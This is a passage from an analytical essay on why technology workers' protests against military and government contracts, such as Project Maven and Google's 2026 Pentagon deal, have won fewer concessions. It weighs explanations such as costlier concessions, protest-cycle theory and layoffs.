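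Some of that gap arose because the Maven letter circulated for months, while in 2026 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, only days before the deal, and many of their colleagues had not heard of it. The number of signers is also a poor measure of leverage, because most of Google's employees do not build AI models. The 200 DeepMind employees who signed the 2024 letter were about 5% of their laboratory, and Google still refused them.

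R varies greatly from person to person. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who campaigned against the deal, relied on this. He recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) deciding he might need only ten people, or perhaps one, if they were hard enough to replace. At the lower threshold in the table, ten departures would have been enough if each cost Google $24 million.

Google clearly values a few people at least that highly. When Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and three colleagues decided to leave and start a company in August 2026, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep them, according to an update to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. But Dean's stated reason was the fun and freedom of a start-up, so he does not belong in Q. No one of comparable standing is known to have threatened to leave before Google signed.

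The employees who left over the contracts went too late to affect the decision. By August, several had publicly given the April deal as their reason, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned in October over what he considered inadequate oversight of military uses (王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, relaying the BBC). Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes one of the laboratory's most damaging runs of departures, but it lists delayed models alongside the fight over defence contracts among the laboratory's troubles. The deal may therefore have harmed Google more than the company expected, though nobody can separate that harm from the effects of its other troubles.

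### Fourteen campaigns compared

The next table lists the campaigns from the earlier sections. It leaves out Anthropic's refusal because the company's leaders decided on it without a staff campaign.

| Campaign | Contract size | Did signers do the contested work? | Timing | Outside pressure | Rival suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | $15 million, with growth forecast | A few | About a year before expiry | Press, academics | Yes | Contract lapsed |
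| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | None | Some | Before launch | Politicians, press | Not relevant | Project ended |
| Google, arbitration, 2018–19 | None | Not relevant | Standing policy | Press, #MeToo, legislators | Not relevant | Largely conceded |
| Google, ethics council, 2019 | None | No | Days after announcement | Academics, campaigners | Not relevant | Council dissolved |
| Microsoft, ICE, 2018 | $19.4 million | Unknown | Months after announcement | National outcry | Yes | Refused |
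| Salesforce, border agency, 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Contract running | National outcry | Yes | Refused, ethics office created |
| GitHub, ICE, 2019 | $200,000 | Unknown | After renewal | Anger over immigration policy | Yes | Refused |
| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | $480 million | Some, already finished | Three months after award | Little | Yes | Refused |
| Amazon, face recognition, 2018–20 | Very small police sales | Unknown | Sales under way | Researchers, then mass protests | Yes | Refused, then suspended |
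| Google and Amazon, Nimbus, from 2021 | $1.2 billion | Unknown | Months after award | Activists, press | Yes | Refused |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Several contracts | Many built the models | Contracts running | Little | Yes | Refused |
| Microsoft, Israeli unit, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Contract running | The Guardian, shareholders | Yes | Some services cut |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Unknown | Some | Days after announcement | Boycott, lawyers | Yes | Terms amended |
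| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | $200 million | Some built the models | Days before signing | Little | Yes | Signed |

The clearest pattern is that employees won more when the company had no existing customer to offend. Google employees got much of what they wanted on arbitration, the ethics council and Dragonfly. The first two involved no customer, and Dragonfly had not launched. Companies made concessions in only four of the eleven disputes over a government customer, and each concession cost them little. Google waited for the Maven contract to expire, and Amazon suspended a product that earned it very little from the police. Microsoft cut off a few services but kept the rest of its Israeli business, while OpenAI amended its contract and kept the customer.

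Those four campaigns also had strong outside support, from journalists, street protesters or users. But outside pressure did not always work. Microsoft and Salesforce kept their immigration contracts in June 2018 during a national outcry over family separation. The outcry was directed mainly at the Trump administration, so the two companies could expect the pressure to ease even if they did nothing.

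Contract size only partly explains which campaigns succeeded. Companies refused to give up the biggest contracts, HoloLens and Nimbus, but GitHub also refused to give up the smallest. The best comparison is between Google's Maven contract and Microsoft's ICE contract, which were of similar size. Both companies responded to staff in June 2018. Google agreed not to renew Maven, while Microsoft kept its contract. Google had faced months of organising by thousands of people, and its contract was about to expire. Microsoft had received a letter from just over 100 employees, which its chief executive answered the same day. Microsoft was also competing for the Pentagon's cloud contract, JEDI, with a much better chance than Google.

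Employees who do the contested work should have more leverage, and nine Google engineers delayed a security feature by refusing to build it. The HoloLens signers could not do this because they had already built the headset. Many of the 2024 DeepMind signers could still have withheld future work, but few publicly threatened to.

A company should find it easier to accept an objection before it signs a contract, because it has no contract to break. Google's 2026 deal is the main exception. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic, so Google had more to lose by refusing.

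Rival suppliers existed in every dispute over a customer, so their existence cannot explain why some campaigns succeeded and others failed. Their actions mattered more. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition within days of IBM's exit from the business, when it would no longer be withdrawing alone. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named eight companies in its 2026 agreements on classified networks. Google's managers could expect the Pentagon to use the other seven if they refused.

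Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of factors that so often occur together, and the cases are not independent, since managers and employees both learned from Maven. The table also overrepresents famous campaigns, some of which became famous because they won. It omits failed petitions that never leaked and concessions that companies made in private. Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms could have stayed private too. Google left in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, but the public learned of it only in April, from a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*.

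### What a larger count of worker actions can add

Abdalla assembled a larger sample for Google and Microsoft. A search of US newspapers returned 11,859 articles. Two people went through the titles, read the 1,201 articles that looked relevant and kept 154, from which they extracted 153 actions. These included 25 lawsuits, seven public resignations and only one strike. Employees have therefore rarely used the tactics that most directly stop work.

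The study cannot show which tactics succeed, because Abdalla recorded what employees did but not how companies responded. Abdalla writes that successes have become rarer, and attributes this partly to retaliation and to contract clauses that stop companies from cancelling under staff pressure. That may well be true, but the count does not test it. The sample is also far from complete. Only about 40% of its actions also appear in Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers.

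Abdalla's closest substitute for outcomes is activists' judgments of 37 types of action. They saw four at a time and chose the most and least effective. An action's score, from −1 to 1, is the share of times they chose it as most effective minus the share of times they chose it as least effective.

Excluding sabotage and violence, forming a union scored highest at 0.75, followed by striking at 0.63 and disruptive workplace protest at 0.58. Quitting in public scored 0.30 and refusing to build something scored 0.20. Petitions and similar internal protests scored −0.20, and quitting quietly was last at −0.75. When activists judged immediate effect instead, refusing to build rose to 0.40 and forming a union fell to almost zero.

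These scores fit Luders's theory fairly well, since activists tended to rate an action higher when it disrupted the company more. Rankings from two halves of the answers also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92. But with so few participants, their agreement may just mean that activists share a theory of what works.

Abdalla also argues that the movement needs a "radical flank", a group with more extreme demands and tactics that makes the moderates look reasonable. In the inequality, such a group would raise S. It could also raise the cost of concession, because managers would worry about rewarding the group. Abdalla acknowledges that the research is mixed, and one study the paper cites found that violent flanks brought more repression but did not necessarily harm a movement's progress.

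### Did giving way become more expensive?

Staff dissent may have lost force after 2018 because concessions became more expensive for companies, as they clearly did for Google. Its original Maven deal was worth $15 million, and by 2026 it had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had supplied its Gemini models to three million defence personnel for unclassified work, according to The Next Web. The industry has also spent more to win defence work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI contractors had increased their defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, although lobbying is better evidence of what companies hope to earn than of what they would lose by conceding.

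Customers have also deliberately made it harder for companies to withdraw, as Israel reportedly did with the Nimbus contract terms. Such terms can also suit managers, who can tell employees that they cannot change the decision.

Government penalties made the biggest difference. Without a penalty (G = 0), it would take 140 departures to change Google's decision in 2026, not far above the 103 needed in 2018. The penalty raises that number to between 240 and 1,140. But the Pentagon first imposed a penalty of this kind in February 2026, so it cannot explain why companies rejected their staff's demands before then.

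Companies had been refusing employees' demands from the start. Microsoft and Salesforce turned their employees down in June 2018, the same month Google announced its withdrawal from Maven. Microsoft probably already had a lot to lose by conceding, because it was competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. GitHub refused its employees in 2019 over a licence it called financially immaterial. The DeepMind letter of 2024 failed almost two years before the government punished Anthropic.

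Two later cases also count against a general rise. Microsoft cut off services to the Israeli unit in 2025, and OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days in 2026. Defence work was worth more to both companies by then than in 2018, but the concessions were narrow and did them little harm, while outside pressure made refusing damaging.

The rising cost of concession therefore explains Google's 2026 decision well and the refusals over Nimbus fairly well, but it explains little about the other cases. Even for Google it is only part of the answer, because about four-fifths fewer people signed the 2026 letter than the 2018 letter against Maven. With costs at their 2018 level, managers would have had to expect one in ten of the 2026 signers to quit before conceding was worthwhile, compared with one in fifty of the Maven signers.

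## Whether dissent declined after 2018, and the theory of protest cycles

Technology workers protested far more often in 2019 and 2020 than in 2018. Layoffs and retaliation, the usual explanations for the decline of staff dissent, therefore assume a decline that did not happen at first. Turnout for the biggest protests over products and customers did fall, and companies conceded less in response.

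### How the archive counts protests

The fullest record is the Collective Action in Tech archive, created by former technology workers, union organisers and a sociologist. According to Boag and colleagues, the archive's creators searched a news database for articles about the computing industry in which a word such as "employee" or "contract" appeared within 25 words of one such as "petition" or "strike". By 2021, about 5% of the entries had come from the public rather than from these searches. The archivists tag entries by type of worker and by subject, such as "ethics".

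*Collective Action in Tech* (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020) defines the industry as companies whose core business is information technology, excluding gaming and digital media. But the archive includes a walkout at the games company Activision Blizzard and attacks by volunteer hackers on Russian government websites. It also counts each action in a campaign separately, so the union drive at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse appears at least five times between October 2021 and April 2022.

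The Wall Street Examiner's *Tech Workers Unite!* gives the archive's worldwide totals up to 2020. The 2021 figure comes from Collective Action in Tech's own review of that year.

| Period | Actions | Scope | White-collar or office workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 68 in total | Worldwide | No separate figure |
| 2019 | 115 | Worldwide | No separate figure |
| 2020 | 124 | Worldwide | Fell |
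| 2021 | 69 | United States only | Rose |

Collective Action in Tech wrote in an editorial that the number of actions tripled each year from 2017 to 2019. Working back from 115 in 2019 gives about 38 actions in 2018 and 13 in 2017, which fits the combined total of 68. The year of Project Maven and the Google walkout, 2018, was therefore near the start of the rise.

Most of the drop from 124 to 69 could come from the change in scope. US actions fell in 2021 from their 2019 high but stayed well above the level of earlier years. The 69 US actions in 2021 exceed the worldwide total for the four years to 2018.

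The last column matters more for staff dissent, because most of the people who object to a product or customer are white-collar employees. Their protests moved in the opposite direction to the total in both years. They fell in 2020, when warehouse and gig workers protested about the pandemic, and rose again in 2021 as those pandemic protests subsided.

### The newspaper series for Google and Microsoft

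Abdalla's newspaper search covers only Google and Microsoft, but it runs to 22 March 2025 and includes actions that individuals take alone, such as suing or leaking. Reported actions at both companies peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, though employees at both remained more active than they had been before 2015.

The two series differ for 2020, when the archive's total was still rising. This is mostly because they count different people. Amazon workers held more actions that year than workers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple combined, according to Collective Action in Tech's report for 2020, and three-quarters of the Amazon actions were about Covid-19. Abdalla's sample excludes Amazon. Both sources show less protest by white-collar staff around 2020 than just before.

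They seem to differ again in 2021, when the archive shows protest by office workers recovering. But protest at the largest companies fell that year, and for the first time in recent years smaller companies accounted for more actions than Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft together. A search for Google and Microsoft would miss a recovery at smaller companies.

### Why the counts are weak evidence

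Both series include only protests that journalists reported. In 2020, 47% of New York Times stories mentioned the pandemic, leaving less room for other news, and the archive's editors warned that coverage of the movement might have peaked even if the movement had not. They also thought that open letters were losing their novelty. A letter that made headlines in 2018 might have gone unreported two years later, so the count could fall even if employees protested just as much.

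The totals also change as people add old events to the archive. The archive's report for 2020 gave 119 actions for that year and 114 for 2019, slightly below the later figures. These revisions do not affect the steep rise before 2019, but the difference between 2019 and 2020 is too small to mean much.

More seriously, the archive stopped growing at 506 actions, the newest from April 2022, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) now lists the project as "put to rest". The archive therefore ends just before the large technology layoffs and has nothing on the AI contracts of 2026. Anyone who claims that protest across the industry has fallen since 2022 is relying on Abdalla's two companies or on a general impression.

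General impressions of tech worker protest depend on a few famous cases. In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, Anonymous and Chau matched 477 of the archive's actions with discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Ten actions attracted 47% of the comments. All ten took place in the United States, and white-collar workers led nine. If the famous protests stopped, programmers could easily conclude that protest in general had stopped, even if others continued.

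### Actions, participants, subjects and victories

A decline in dissent could mean fewer actions, fewer participants, a smaller share of protests being about ethics, or a smaller share succeeding, and these four measures did not move together.

Measured by the number of actions, dissent did not decline after 2018. The number rose steeply until 2019 and fell somewhat by 2021. Anway notes on the labour law blog OnLabor that more than 80% of the actions in the decade to 2021 had taken place since 2019.

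Participation is harder to track because news articles often omit the number of people involved. No later protest over a product or customer is known to have matched the nearly 5,000 signatures against Maven, and no later protest of any kind at Google has matched the 20,000 people in the walkout. The anonymous Nimbus letter of 2021 had about 400 supporters at two companies, and opposition to Google's Pentagon deal in 2026 drew about 1,000 signers. Employees could still gather large numbers on other subjects, as in April 2021, when more than 2,000 Alphabet workers signed a petition asking the company to stop protecting harassers. So turnout probably fell for protests about customers in particular, although the later campaigns also had less time or faced more secrecy.

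The share of protests about ethics probably fell too. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) studied technology professionals such as software engineers and product managers. They distinguish social activism, which includes objections to what a company does in the world, from labour activism over "bread-and-butter" issues such as pay. Professionals have engaged in much more labour activism since 2017, and it tended to follow periods of intense social activism. In a regression analysis, labour activism was more likely at a company six months to a year after social activism there.

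Tan and colleagues propose that professionals first protest because they want their work to benefit society. In their account, protesting together creates solidarity but also brings staff into conflict with managers, and they start to see themselves as employees with interests of their own. The timing fits this account, but it would also fit a company whose management was getting worse, since staff might object to its customers first and their own treatment later.

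The study used the archive as a primary source, so its support for the archive isn't fully independent. The archive's maintainers include Tan and Mazo, as well as Tarnoff, who interviewed the Maven organiser known as Kim.

The share of protests about ethics can fall simply because protests about pay multiply, so a falling share does not mean that ethical protest disappeared. The archive's tags can't settle whether it declined, partly because the "ethics" tag is so broad. About half of the archive's white-collar entries have the tag, compared with 9% of its blue-collar entries, but it also covers a memorial that couriers held in 2018 for a colleague who died making a delivery. They wanted the company, Caviar, to pay for the funeral and give riders a starting wage of $20 an hour.

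The archive records the outcomes of many actions, but inconsistently, and an entry about one action can't show whether the whole campaign succeeded. From reading the entries, Boag and colleagues thought that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1–3% of a company's staff could sometimes win through bad publicity alone. Companies then learned that they could wait out a letter with no threat behind it. Boag and colleagues compare this to the "fog of enactment", the political scientist Leah Stokes's term for the period in which powerful interests misjudge a new policy before they learn how to fight it.

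The fourteen campaigns compared earlier support only part of that. Of the nine that began in 2018 or 2019, five eventually brought a concession, compared with two of the five that began later. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The change in what companies conceded is clearer. Google abandoned whole projects in 2018, while Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each kept the customer and adjusted the terms.

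Google made all the concessions in 2018 and 2019. The other companies refused from the start, before they had much experience to learn from. The supposed decline of staff dissent is therefore largely a change at one company that had been unusually willing to make concessions.

Employees at other companies still won when their demands were easy to meet. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* describes how more than 2,000 Apple employees petitioned in 2021 against a newly hired executive who they said held harmful views about women and people of color, and the executive left.

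### Tarrow's theory of protest cycles

Sociologists have seen this pattern of sudden growth, partial decline and new organisations in many other movements. The best-known account is by Sidney Tarrow, an American political scientist who had studied the strikes, student occupations and political violence in Italy between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s. His book *Power in Movement* explains the rise and fall of movements mainly by changes in political opportunity, meaning the signs that protest might now succeed.

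A protest cycle starts when opportunities open, for instance because the authorities are divided or protesters gain allies. The first groups to act show that the authorities are vulnerable, and groups with other grievances copy them. A passage quoted in *Cycles of protest* lists features that these cycles share, including spread across places and sectors, new organisations, and new "master frames", which are shared ways of describing what is wrong.

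Disruption then loses its power. Notes on the book at adambrown.info give three reasons: formal organisations move away from disruptive tactics, police and elites learn to counter them, and individuals lose interest. Less committed people tend to drop out first. Those who remain disagree about what to do and split into moderates, who are willing to compromise and work through institutions, and radicals, who turn to more confrontational tactics. Some of the moderates' organisations outlive the protests.

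For technology workers, the opportunities would include sympathetic journalists, disagreement among managers, and a job market in which a fired engineer can quickly find work. Google employees had all three in 2018.

### Spread

Protest spread between 2018 and 2021 much as the theory predicts. Employees at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce followed Google's within weeks, and Apple's US workers, who had not previously taken part in public activism, joined in 2021. An article in Logic points out that Google employees had usually thought of themselves as professionals or entrepreneurs. The walkout's organisers nevertheless used a labour movement tactic and included contractors in their demands, which looks like a new master frame.

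Sometimes there is direct evidence that workers at one company imitated those at another. In March 2021, workers at the software company Glitch signed what Boag and colleagues call the first collective agreement for software engineers. Less than a month later, employees of Mobilize announced a union and named Glitch as an inspiration.

But protests can also multiply because many people face the same problem at once. Amazon's warehouse workers had enough reason to protest in 2020 even if they had never heard of Project Maven. Counting their protests as part of a wave that began at Google overstates how far that wave spread.

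### Exhaustion

The evidence for exhaustion is mixed. White-collar actions fell in 2020, and the archive's editors had noticed that open letters were losing their effect. But they also attributed the slowdown to working from home, which had separated colleagues, and to the firing of prominent activists by Google and Amazon. The firings fit Tarrow's theory, in which elites fight back, but the pandemic was an outside event. Office workers also organised more in 2021 than in 2020, which would be surprising if they were exhausted.

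### Moderates and radicals

Abdalla finds no radical flank among technology workers and takes this as a sign that the movement is still in its infancy. That reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that the protest cycle peaked around 2019, because a radical flank should then have split off by now.

Dissenting staff are more divided than Abdalla allows. Protesters occupied executives' offices at Google in 2024 and at Microsoft in 2025. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whose essay Abdalla quotes, urges workers at companies complicit in wrongdoing to quit or get fired as loudly as possible, and argues that organising "does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely". In early 2026, by contrast, Alex Turner drafted contract language for Google's managers that would have allowed some military uses.

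The prediction is at best half right. These people disagree about both aims and methods, but they were mostly pursuing different causes, and there is little sign that they competed for the same supporters or denounced one another, as factions in Tarrow's Italian movements did.

### Lasting organisations and the Alphabet Workers Union

The shift to lasting organisations is much easier to see. Workers formed at least a dozen unions and works councils worldwide in 2020 and 12 unions in the United States alone in 2021. Some had little formal power. Progressive International's *2020* notes that the new works councils at Google in Zurich and at three companies in Berlin had no collective bargaining rights.

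The Alphabet Workers Union is the clearest link between the protests of 2018 and a permanent organisation. It went public in January 2021 with more than 500 members in the United States and Canada. Its aims, according to *Worker power in the tech industry*, were "to create a democratic process for workers to wield decision-making power" and to pursue social, economic and environmental justice. Membership was open to employees and to contractors, who made up over half of the company's workforce.

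The union started with only 500 members. Google had about 140,000 employees in 2021, and almost ten times as many people had signed the Maven letter as had joined the union. But union members stay involved after a dispute ends. Alphabet workers took 12 publicly reported actions that year, and the union organised many of them.

The union's best-documented early successes concerned pay and recognition. In October 2021, a Google subcontractor called Modis stopped paying a weekly $200 bonus to temporary data centre workers. The workers sent managers more than 100 messages and discussed stopping work, and Modis agreed to continue the payments until 19 December. In March 2022, ten contractors who worked on Google Fiber, the company's internet service, voted to join the union and became its first official bargaining unit. Neither success gave members a say over what Google built or whom it sold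 to.

In Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's figures, the fall in the number of actions in 2021 came from warehouse, gig and other non-office workers. Office workers formed a record number of unions and also took more action overall. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya told MIT Technology Review that the total fell because workers had moved from open letters to unions, which take much longer to organise. Office workers may well have changed tactics, but that can't be why the total fell, since they took more action than before.

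Communications of the ACM traces the Alphabet union to a campaign by the Communications Workers of America, an established union that wanted members in technology and gaming. With its help, employees could have organised even if they had never tired of protest.

Scholars disagree about whether a movement that turns to institutions has succeeded or faded. Goldstone (2004) recounts the sociologist William Gamson's argument that acceptance as a legitimate participant is a form of success, even if the movement achieves none of its policies. Others equate the turn to institutions with demobilisation. The Alphabet union has not won this acceptance from Google itself, which has no duty to bargain with it. But permanent organisations preserve knowledge. Abdalla argues that firing a few activists is less likely to end a movement now that it has such organisations and networks connecting workers at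 different companies. The Tech Workers Coalition, whose members petitioned over Maven in 2018, has since promoted a weekend of action against data centres and published advice on corporate targets for protests against ICE.

### The renewed protest of 2026

Protest over military and government customers revived in 2026. Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's limits, Google employees opposed their own company's Pentagon deal, and DeepMind staff campaigned for union recognition. This does not refute Tarrow's theory, because cycles can recur, but the timing of the revival is hard to explain.

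Google's staff protested in a year when success looked unlikely, which is hard to square with the theory that people protest when they expect to succeed. The government had just punished Anthropic, and Google had more to lose than ever by giving way to its staff. A threat explains the timing better, because the Pentagon was demanding that AI companies accept every lawful use, and employees had only days or weeks to object. A defender of the theory could reply that Anthropic's refusal had divided the industry's leaders, and that Tarrow counts divided elites as an opportunity for protest. Both accounts are plausible, which is a weakness in a theory meant to predict when protest will occur.

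### What would count against the theory

Tarrow's theory is difficult to refute with the history of a single industry. New organisations can be a sign that a wave is growing or that it is ending, and any revival can count as the start of another cycle. Most movements that grow quickly eventually shrink, so a peak followed by a fall is weak evidence for the theory.

A better test would be whether the founders of the new unions had joined the earlier protests. If most had not, the unions would not be a product of the cycle. Tan and colleagues found that labour activism tended to follow social activism at the same company, which suggests that the unions did grow out of the protests. In their account, people organise because protesting together has drawn them closer, not because they have tired of it. This supports Tarrow's prediction of lasting organisations but casts doubt on exhaustion as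 the reason for them.

Timing could also distinguish exhaustion from an outside cause. If protest wears people out, it should have declined at Google well before it declined at Apple, where it began three years later. A simultaneous decline at companies where protest began at such different times would count against the theory and suggest a cause that affected all of them, such as the layoffs that began in 2022. In Abdalla's series, protest declined at Google and Microsoft at about the same time, but it had also begun at about the same time, so that comparison favours neither explanation.

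## Layoffs and the weaker job market as an explanation

Layoffs are probably part of the reason staff dissent is weak, but companies had started refusing their employees' demands more than four years before the large technology layoffs began in late 2022. A common explanation is that these layoffs left employees afraid to challenge management. Platformer argued in 2024 that layoffs and slow hiring had given employers more leverage than at any time since the pandemic began.

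### How slack could weaken dissent

Losing a job costs more when job seekers outnumber openings, which economists call labour-market slack. Suppose an engineer earning $300,000 a year thinks that signing a letter carries a 5% chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $2,500 if finding another job takes two months and $15,000 if it takes a year. The salary and the risk are invented, but some of the organisers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed had been out of work for well over a year.

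Managers can make the same calculation, so they expect fewer people to resign, and replacing those who do costs less. On the earlier estimate for Project Maven, conceding became worthwhile at 103 expected departures costing $1 million each. If a weaker job market had cut the cost of each departure to $500,000, the threshold would have been 206. Each signer would also have been less likely to leave, so the same letter would have put much less pressure on managers.

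Layoffs can frighten employees even if the company never punishes anyone for protesting. An employee may fear that the manager choosing names for the next round will remember that they signed a petition. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that after repeated layoffs "people were worried that their name would be added to the next list". Layoffs can also remove the organisers. At one company, a union dissolved after management offered every employee a buyout and most took it.

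But a weak job market can also encourage dissent. In Hirschman's account of exit and voice, people who cannot leave have more reason to speak up. An organiser in the same interviews recalled that colleagues used to avoid union work by saying they were already looking for another job. The organiser wanted to ask them where they would go. The threat of layoffs also led many interviewees to organise. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*. The next month, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter about AI.

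Protests like these are at least partly about the workers' own jobs. A weak job market may therefore lead workers to protest more about job security and less about their companies' customers, without reducing the total amount of protest. However, technology professionals had begun to protest more about pay and conditions well before 2022.

### Workers on employer-sponsored visas

Many engineers in the United States hold an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that ties their immigration status to the employer sponsoring them. If the job ends, they normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. That may be enough time when companies are competing for engineers, but not when a job search takes many months. Sum and colleagues found that H-1B workers were cautious about publicly supporting a union because they feared retaliation and deportation.

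Visa holders also cannot easily threaten to quit, and their managers know it. But technology companies employed many visa holders in 2018 too, so visa dependence alone cannot explain a later decline. At most, it could make the effect of a weak job market worse. The study also relies on organisers' descriptions of their workplaces and does not compare how often visa holders and citizens take part in protests.

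### Layoffs and job openings from 2018 to 2026

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its figures for technology companies show two waves. The table shows these figures beside an index of software job adverts on the website Indeed (February 2020 = 100).

| Year | US technology job cuts announced | Software job adverts | Large cuts |
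|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14,230 | Series not yet started | |
| 2019 | 64,166 | Series not yet started | |
| 2020 | 77,826 (to November) | About 65 in mid-year | |
| 2021 | 12,975 | Rising | |
| 2022 | 97,171 | About 230 at the mid-year peak | Meta 11,000 |
| 2023 | 168,032 | Falling | Amazon 18,000, Google 12,000 |
| 2024 | 133,988 | Just over 70 in February | |
| 2025 | 154,445 | 66 in February, 67 in December | Meta 5%, Microsoft 3%, Amazon 14,000 |
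| 2026 | 178,450 (to November) | 72 in May | Meta 10% |

The first wave started in 2019, when announced cuts rose more than fourfold, according to the firm's *January Job Cut Report* (2020). Gately (2020) reported in *Tech Company Layoffs Jumped 351% Last Year, December Hiring Sluggish* that they climbed from 4,731 in the first quarter to 23,909 in the fourth. The pandemic then pushed the total higher, as the *November 2020 Job Cuts Report* (2020) recorded. Carta's *Startup Layoffs From COVID Boom to AI Era Tracked*, which covers about 60,000 US start-ups, shows that their layoffs instead stayed low in 2018 and 2019, then spiked in April 2020.

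In 2021, employers across all industries announced the fewest job cuts since the count began in 1993, and a record 4.5 million Americans quit their jobs that November (Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Dec-21 Job Cuts Report* (2022)). Gergely's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* calls 2021 and 2022 the hottest technology job market of all time. There were 3.5 times as many software vacancies at the mid-2022 peak as in early 2025.

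The second wave began in November 2022, when technology companies announced 52,711 job cuts, followed by 16,193 in December (CME Group, 2023). Together, these were 71% of technology's total for the year in the *Dec 2022 Challenger Report* (2023). Meta cut 13% of its workforce that November (Fortune, 2023), and Google announced 12,000 cuts on 20 January 2023 (Morris, *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year’s number*, 2023). Announced cuts fell in 2024 (*Job Cuts Rise 5.5% Over Last Year; 38,792 in December 2024*, 2025) but rose in each of the next two years. Technology accounts for 26% of all cuts announced in 2026, according to Blumenfeld (*Challenger Report*, 2026).

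None of these figures is precise. Challenger's total for technology rose by 15% in 2025 (*2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026)), but Layoffs.fyi's count fell that year from 152,922 people to 122,549, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*. Layoffs.fyi covers companies worldwide and includes only verified cuts, so it probably misses many. The data on job adverts is also incomplete. Gergely found 663 Microsoft jobs on Indeed when the company's own site listed more than 1,000 with "software" in the description.

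Job adverts test this explanation better than layoffs do, because a company can lay people off while its competitors are hiring. Adverts for software developers have risen a little since early 2025 but remain well below their pre-pandemic level. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* put the index at 72 on 1 May 2026. The weakness is mostly confined to technology. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) puts US unemployment at only 4.1% in October 2026. A dismissed engineer can probably find work, but may struggle to match a salary from Google or Meta.

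### Strikes and the business cycle

Economists have studied how the job market affects ordinary strikes, which are mostly about pay. *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity* (Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson, 1969) compared quarterly US strike counts from 1952 to 1967 with unemployment and other economic conditions, and found that unions struck less often when unemployment was high. *The Duration of Contract Strikes in U.S. Manufacturing* (John Kennan, 1985) studied 566 strikes between 1968 and 1976 and found that strikes lasted longer when business was poor.

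*A Good Time to Stay Out?* (Paul Devereux and Robert Hart, 2011) used records of strikes in British engineering from 1920 to 1970 and found that unions tended to get better outcomes when national unemployment was lower. Pay strikes also lasted longer in bad economic times, but for strikes after the Second World War, this effect shrank considerably once the analysis allowed for differences between the unions and firms involved. Some of the apparent effect of the business cycle therefore came from different groups striking at different times.

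This research supports the idea that a weak job market makes workers less likely to protest and less likely to win, but it applies only loosely to objections about which customers a company serves. In a boom, an employer can more easily afford a pay rise and loses more sales during a stoppage. A shortage of engineers makes them more expensive to lose, but it doesn't make it cheaper to drop a military customer. Strikers also usually have a union behind them, and most of the technology employees who signed letters had none.

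### Companies refused before the layoffs

A weak job market doesn't seem to be the main reason for companies' refusals, because the refusals would then have started around November 2022. Microsoft and Salesforce had already refused in June 2018, a year with very few technology layoffs, and Microsoft refused again over HoloLens in February 2019, before that year's cuts had grown much. GitHub's refusal in October 2019 fits the explanation somewhat better, because cuts were rising quickly by then.

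If a weaker job market had cost employees their influence, the tight market of 2021 should have restored it. Apple did part with an executive after a staff petition that year, but Google and Amazon refused to give up Project Nimbus. Google had therefore stopped conceding on this kind of contract at least 15 months before it announced its mass layoff. The signers of the Nimbus letter stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, even though it was an excellent time to look for another job. A defender of the explanation could argue that the market began to turn in 2019 and that Google and Amazon fired prominent activists over the following year or so, but that would not explain why the two companies still refused in 2021.

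Some managers were willing to lose staff even before the job market weakened. In 2020, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase told employees to keep political causes out of work and offered severance to anyone who disagreed. About 60 of its roughly 600 employees left, according to Platformer. Threatening to quit has little force against a manager who would be glad to see the critics go, even when workers are hard to replace.

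Companies also did not concede less often after the layoffs began. Among the fourteen campaigns compared earlier, half of those that started before November 2022 brought a concession, as did half of those that started later. The numbers are tiny, but if a weaker job market had a large effect on companies' decisions, it ought to be easier to see. Amazon went against the predicted pattern. It defended selling face recognition to the police in 2018, when the job market was good, and suspended the sales in June 2020, when software job adverts had collapsed.

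Microsoft's record also fits the job-market explanation poorly. In 2020, it sold its stake in an Israeli face recognition start-up after protests by thousands of employees and activists, according to the Daily Herald's *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*. In spring 2025, it fired two employees who had interrupted an event over its work for Israel. The newspaper presents this as evidence of a harder line, which it attributes partly to the job market. But in September 2025, with the market still weak, Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit.

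### Fewer protesters

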